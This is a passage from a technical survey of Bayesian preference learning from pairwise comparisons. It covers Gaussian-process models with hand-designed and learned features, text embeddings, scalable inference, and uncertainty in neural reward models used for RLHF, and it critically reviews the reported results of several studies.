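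Each run had 20 comparisons, about three per parameter, and took about 21 minutes including validation. Users then preferred the chosen setting to a random one 90.7% of the time. If users made no errors, the best of about ten random settings would do equally well, by the same calculation as for LineCoSpar. The best of 40 random settings, the most that 20 comparisons can include, would win 98% of the time. The validation again included no settings from another search method, so it can't show whether focusing on well-liked regions helped.

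### Making each answer go further

When a user has to tune a device for several conditions, answers from one condition can help estimate preferences in another. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, added the walking speed or the lifted load to the GP's inputs and reanalysed data from nine users of ankle and elbow exoskeletons. With five trials per condition, the average correlation between the estimated utilities and those from the full data rose from 0.644 to 0.720 for the ankle and from 0.476 to 0.526 for the elbow. Separate models would have needed about 8 trials per condition for the ankle and 6 for the elbow to do as well. In simulations, sharing answers made the estimates worse when preferences changed abruptly between conditions.

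Another option is to reduce the number of parameters that describe each choice before asking any questions. In *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs*, Owaki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) replaced nine parameters of a car wheel with five learned ones. The 40 participants in their study came closer to a target shape with the five. But the researchers had first removed invalid designs, which made up almost 99% of all combinations. When they skipped this step in simulations, reducing the number of parameters made the search worse.

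## Learning from comparisons through features and neural networks

A gait on the Atalante has six parameters, but a text, an image or a robot's movement can take thousands of numbers to describe in full. Comparisons alone don't provide enough information to search over that many numbers. Researchers therefore usually describe each option with a shorter list of numbers, called features, and learn the utility as a function of those. They can design the features by hand, take them from a model trained on other data, or learn them along with the utility. Learning more of the description reduces design work but requires more data.

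### Features designed by hand

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, fitted a pairwise GP to robot movements. They write the utility of a trajectory ξ, which is a starting position and a sequence of actions, as

R(ξ) = f(Ψ(ξ))

Here Ψ computes a few features and f has a GP prior. The method uses the probit likelihood and the Laplace approximation, and selects the pair with the highest information gain for the next comparison. Adding a constant to all utilities doesn't change the comparisons, so the method fixes their level by setting f to zero at a reference point x̄. With prior variance 1, this changes the kernel to k(x, x′) − k(x, x̄) k(x̄, x′), which is the prior covariance conditional on the utility at x̄.

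Most earlier methods for choosing such questions assumed that the utility is a weighted sum of the features. Bıyık and colleagues compared the GP with a linear model in two simulations, a driving task with four features (speed, heading, distance to another car and distance to the lane centre) and a task with two features in which a robot tosses a capsule. When the simulated user's utility was quadratic, the GP predicted the user's answers better than the linear model did. When it was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the GP caught up within the 200 questions.

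In both tasks, the GP also learned faster from chosen questions than from random ones, but this result depends on the test set. Random actions mostly produce dull trajectories, such as a car that hardly moves, so the researchers tested on a deliberately varied selection. They note that with too many test trajectories, most would be dull again, and random questions could look as good or better.

Ten people then taught a robot arm a variant of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9, and the robot had no access to these scores. The only features were the speed and angle of the shot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, and the method's model then predicted their answers to 5 random questions. They also rated each model's best shot from 1 to 9.

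| Model | Questions | Correct predictions | Rating of the best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP | Chosen | 74% | 6.9 |
| GP | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear | Chosen | 62% | 3.4 |

The GP with chosen questions was significantly better on both measures, although the accuracies come from only 50 test answers per method, about 37 correct against 31. The task also puts the linear model at a disadvantage. A weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest at the edge of the range, so it can't represent a preference for a target in the middle. A linear model would have needed more complex features, such as the distance to every target. The GP needed only two simple ones, but Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to design them, and they also list the heavy computation with many features as a limitation.

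### Differences that the features leave out

Suppose the features of a car ride are its average speed and the smallest distance to another car. A ride at a steady 50 km/h and one that keeps switching between 30 and 70 km/h can have the same values for both features, though any passenger would notice the difference. The GP then assigns both rides the same utility and predicts a 50% chance that either is preferred, however many comparisons it is trained on.

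The model also has no uncertainty about the difference between the two rides. Bıyık and colleagues proved that comparing a trajectory with itself has an information gain of zero. Their proof uses only the features, so it also applies to two different rides with the same features. A rule that maximises information gain will therefore avoid asking for a comparison of these rides, although only that question could show the designer what the features leave out.

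When the user compares these rides with others, the missing feature acts like noise. Suppose the part of the utility that depends on the features and the part that doesn't each have variance 1, and σ² is 0.5. A model that has perfectly learned only the first part correctly predicts 72% of the user's answers about random pairs, compared with 85% for a model that has learned both. Extra comparisons cannot close this gap.

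### Many comparisons between texts

Features for texts often come from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2018) combined embeddings with linguistic features to predict which arguments people find convincing. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2019) extended the method to model differences between people. Its data included about 16,400 training comparisons and 1,052 arguments from online debates, each described by 32,310 features.

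The number of features isn't the main computational problem, because the kernel reduces each pair of texts to a single number. But the covariance matrix has one row per text, so a million texts would need the same 8 terabytes as a million gaits. Simpson and Gurevych avoid this with inducing points, a small set of M artificial items whose utilities summarise the whole function. If û holds the estimated utilities of these points, K_M their prior covariances and k_M(x) their covariances with text x, the estimate for x is

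μ(x) = k_M(x)ᵀ K_M⁻¹ û

This reduces the computation from the order of N³ for N texts to N M². Stochastic variational inference then removes the dependence on N from each update:

1. Place the inducing points at the centres of clusters of similar texts.
2. Draw a random batch of B comparisons.
3. Replace the curved likelihood of each comparison with a straight line plus Gaussian noise, so that exact formulas for Gaussian data apply.
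4. Update û and its covariance as if the whole dataset resembled this batch, then average the result with the previous estimate, giving later batches less weight.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a lower bound on the evidence stops rising.

Each update needs only a random batch of comparisons because the data enter this bound as a sum with one term per comparison. An update takes on the order of B M² + B² M + M³ operations. With the M = 500 inducing points and batches of B = 200 used for the arguments, that is about 195 million, regardless of the dataset's size. The cube of the number of texts, 1,052, is only about 1.2 billion, so several updates use up most or all of the saving here. For a million texts, the cube would be 10¹⁸.

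Each test used arguments for one side of one debate, none of which had appeared in training. A GP with one utility function for everyone predicted the crowd's overall preference in 77% of pairs. The 2019 model also lets people differ, with the utility of text x for person u given by

f(x, u) = t(x) + Σ_c v_c(x) w_c(u)

where t is shared by everyone, each v_c is a pattern of taste, and w_c(u) is how far person u follows it. This raised the accuracy for the crowd to 79% and for individual workers from 71% to 72%. In a separate test with ten kinds of sushi and 100 people, the model did as well with inducing points as without them, though so small a dataset hardly needs them.

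Simpson and Gurevych multiplied their usual lengthscales by 20 times the square root of the number of features, a factor of about 3,600. This was an early use of dimension-scaled lengthscales with comparisons, for prediction rather than optimisation. With lengthscales this long, typical arguments have correlations of around 0.99, and the utility is close to a linear function of the features.

Their embedding features average the vectors of all the words in a text, which discards word order. "Fund buses, not roads" and "Fund roads, not buses" have the same average, so only the added linguistic features could distinguish them.

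### Features learned from judgements

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization of High-Dimensional Outputs with Human Feedback*, learn the short description itself. Their process has adjustable settings and produces images, texts or robot trajectories. As in the earlier framework of Lin and colleagues, a person compares outputs, and the program separately learns which settings produce which outputs. Feng and colleagues compress each output into a few numbers, training the compression both to reconstruct the output and to predict the person's judgements.

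Training for both goals avoids the weaknesses of training for either one alone. Suppose portraits vary greatly in lighting and only slightly in facial expression. Compression trained only for reconstruction would keep the lighting and might lose the expression, even if the person cares only about expression. Training on judgements alone would require too many answers from the person. Feng and colleagues report a significant improvement over the baseline methods.

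Language models provide a ready-made description of a text by turning all of it into one embedding. These embeddings contain information about preferences. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that answers with the same preference label had more similar internal representations than answers with different labels, especially in the network's deeper layers. But such a correlation can arise because people who agree also tend to use the same words.

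*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) separates wording from opinion. In one example, the original text says that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. A second text keeps nearly all the words but changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". A third expresses the original opinion in different words. A standard embedding gave the text with the opposite opinion a higher similarity to the original (0.87) than the text with the same opinion (0.82).

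A GP on these embeddings would generalize a user's answers to the wrong text. Suppose the user prefers the original to an unrelated text. The table shows how much this answer raises each text's expected utility. The embeddings are scaled to length 1, and the GP has a squared exponential kernel with lengthscale 0.5, prior variance 1 and σ² = 0.5. The last two columns use an embedding projection that Blair and colleagues learned from people's votes.

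| Text | Similarity, standard | Rise in utility | Similarity, projected | Rise in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Opposite opinion, similar words | 0.87 | 0.27 | −0.74 | 0.00 |
| Same opinion, different words | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.44 |

Blair and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write 875 such sets of texts. Four standard embeddings put the matching opinion closer to the original in only 6% to 48% of them. The same embeddings ordered 58% to 65% of pairs correctly on statements that participants in online debates had rated, so the failure is less severe in ordinary data.

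The projection is a linear map to 20 dimensions, fitted separately for each topic. It raised the accuracy of the best of the four embeddings from 65% to 78% on the participants' ratings and from 48% to 81% on the constructed texts. A nonlinear map did worse on both. The embedding therefore contained the difference between the two opinions but gave it too little weight. Comparisons can correct a weight, but they can't recover information that the features leave out, such as word order when the feature is an average over words, or sudden braking when it is an average speed.

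Recent work has also fitted GPs to numerical data using embeddings as inputs. *AI-for-Science Low-code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) describes a GP that predicts scores for computer programs from their language-model embeddings. *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* (2026) trains a neural network and a GP together, so that the network compresses each image into four or six numbers that suit the GP. It warns that the GP's uncertainty then leaves out uncertainty about the network's weights. If the data were comparisons, the joint training would also be approximate.

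### Neural reward models

A neural network can also replace the GP entirely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a network called a reward model to score a language model's answers, then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. The reward model learns from comparisons through the same logistic likelihood as before, with its score as the utility.

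Training a neural network normally produces one set of weights, and so one score per answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that such a model doesn't indicate when its scores are unreliable. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) explain why the Bayesian methods that work for linear models and GPs didn't carry over to neural networks. Rules for choosing questions typically need samples from the distribution of the weights, and a Gaussian over 6 million weights has a covariance matrix with 36 trillion entries.

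The common substitute is an ensemble of separately trained networks, with the spread of their scores serving as the uncertainty. Comparisons don't fix the overall level of the utilities, so two networks that agree on every comparison can still give scores that differ by a constant, which adds to the spread. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, therefore adds a penalty during training that keeps scores centred near zero.

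### Restoring uncertainty in the last layer

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, restore part of the uncertainty with a Laplace approximation for the network's last layer only. In their language-model test, this layer has about 512 weights, so the matrix stays small no matter how many comparisons people make. Their method chooses questions as follows:

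1. Train the reward model on the comparisons so far, and fit a Gaussian to the weights of the last layer.
2. Draw scores for a set of candidate answers from this Gaussian, and select the candidate with the highest score.
3. Give every possible rival a score of α times its strength plus 1 − α times the uncertainty about whether it would lose to the selected candidate, with both quantities standardised.
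4. Ask for a comparison with the rival that has the highest score.

Cercola and colleagues first compared this method with a pairwise GP on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a narrow curved valley. Each run could take up to ten hours. With two parameters, the neural method's final error was 44% lower on average than the GP's. With ten parameters, the neural method completed all 4,000 comparisons, while the GP ran out of memory after 650. They considered the GP infeasible with 50 parameters.

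These results reflect the GP program more than GPs in general. The covariance matrix for 650 comparisons has at most 1,300 rows and takes about 14 megabytes, while the computer had 13 gigabytes of memory. With two parameters, the GP took ten hours for about 850 comparisons, or 42 seconds each. TuRPBO, which also uses a pairwise GP, took less than 2 seconds per question with 32 parameters. The neural method's real advantage is with many thousands of comparisons, which a single user would never provide.

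In the second test, the reward model was based on Pythia-70M, a small language model. Another reward model, PairRM, provided the preference labels in place of human judges. The table shows how often the trained model predicted PairRM's preference on new questions.

| Choice of pairs | 1,400 comparisons, average of 3 runs | 3,500 comparisons, 1 run |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| Most uncertain rival (α = 0) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
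| Mixture (α = 0.5) | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Strong rival (α = 1) | 59.3% | 63.5% |

Choosing questions helped in both columns, but accuracy stayed fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. Cercola and colleagues suggest that strong rivals become more useful as uncertainty falls. The evidence is weak, because the three settings of α are nearly tied after 1,400 comparisons and the larger test had only one run. Accuracy with random pairs fell when the model received more data, which suggests that chance affects these figures by at least a point or so.

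Zhou and Biyik keep some uncertainty about the whole network instead. They write its weights as θ = Az + θ*, where θ* comes from initial training, A is a fixed matrix and z is a short vector. This applies the idea of random embeddings to the network's weights instead of the options, although A usually comes from the path the weights took during initial training. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, updates a Gaussian over z after every answer. Like Simpson and Gurevych, they replace the curved likelihood with a straight line. On simulated control tasks, the method matched or beat four other Bayesian methods in accuracy per comparison and ran much faster.

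### A pairwise GP on language-model embeddings

A Bayesian last layer on a fixed network is a pairwise GP. Here z is the embedding of an answer, and the answer's score is θᵀz. If the weights θ have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1/λ, the scores follow a GP with the linear kernel zᵀz′/λ.

*RewardUQ* tested this model and three alternatives on language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The uncertainty depends on the matrix

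H = λI + Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the winner and the loser. The weight w is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the observed answer. To save computation, *RewardUQ* sets every w to 1. Swapping the winner and the loser then leaves H unchanged, so the uncertainty again depends only on which questions people answered, as it does with ratings. In exchange, an obvious comparison counts as much as a close one. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, every comparison also counts at least four times too much. Rescaling the uncertainty can correct its overall size but not the balance between comparisons.

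The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but an ensemble of small networks on the same embeddings beat it on one of the three training datasets. The choice of embedding mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods did well when the underlying model had already been trained on about 26 million preference comparisons. With embeddings from a general-purpose language model, they did worse than methods that also adjusted the network, including one that did so before estimating uncertainty.

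A single user's few dozen answers can't train such an embedding, but they could adjust a last layer on top of an embedding trained on other people's comparisons. However, the shared embedding may give little weight to a difference that matters mainly to this user. The model would then predict with high confidence that two options that differ in this way are almost equally good, and the user would rarely be asked to compare them.
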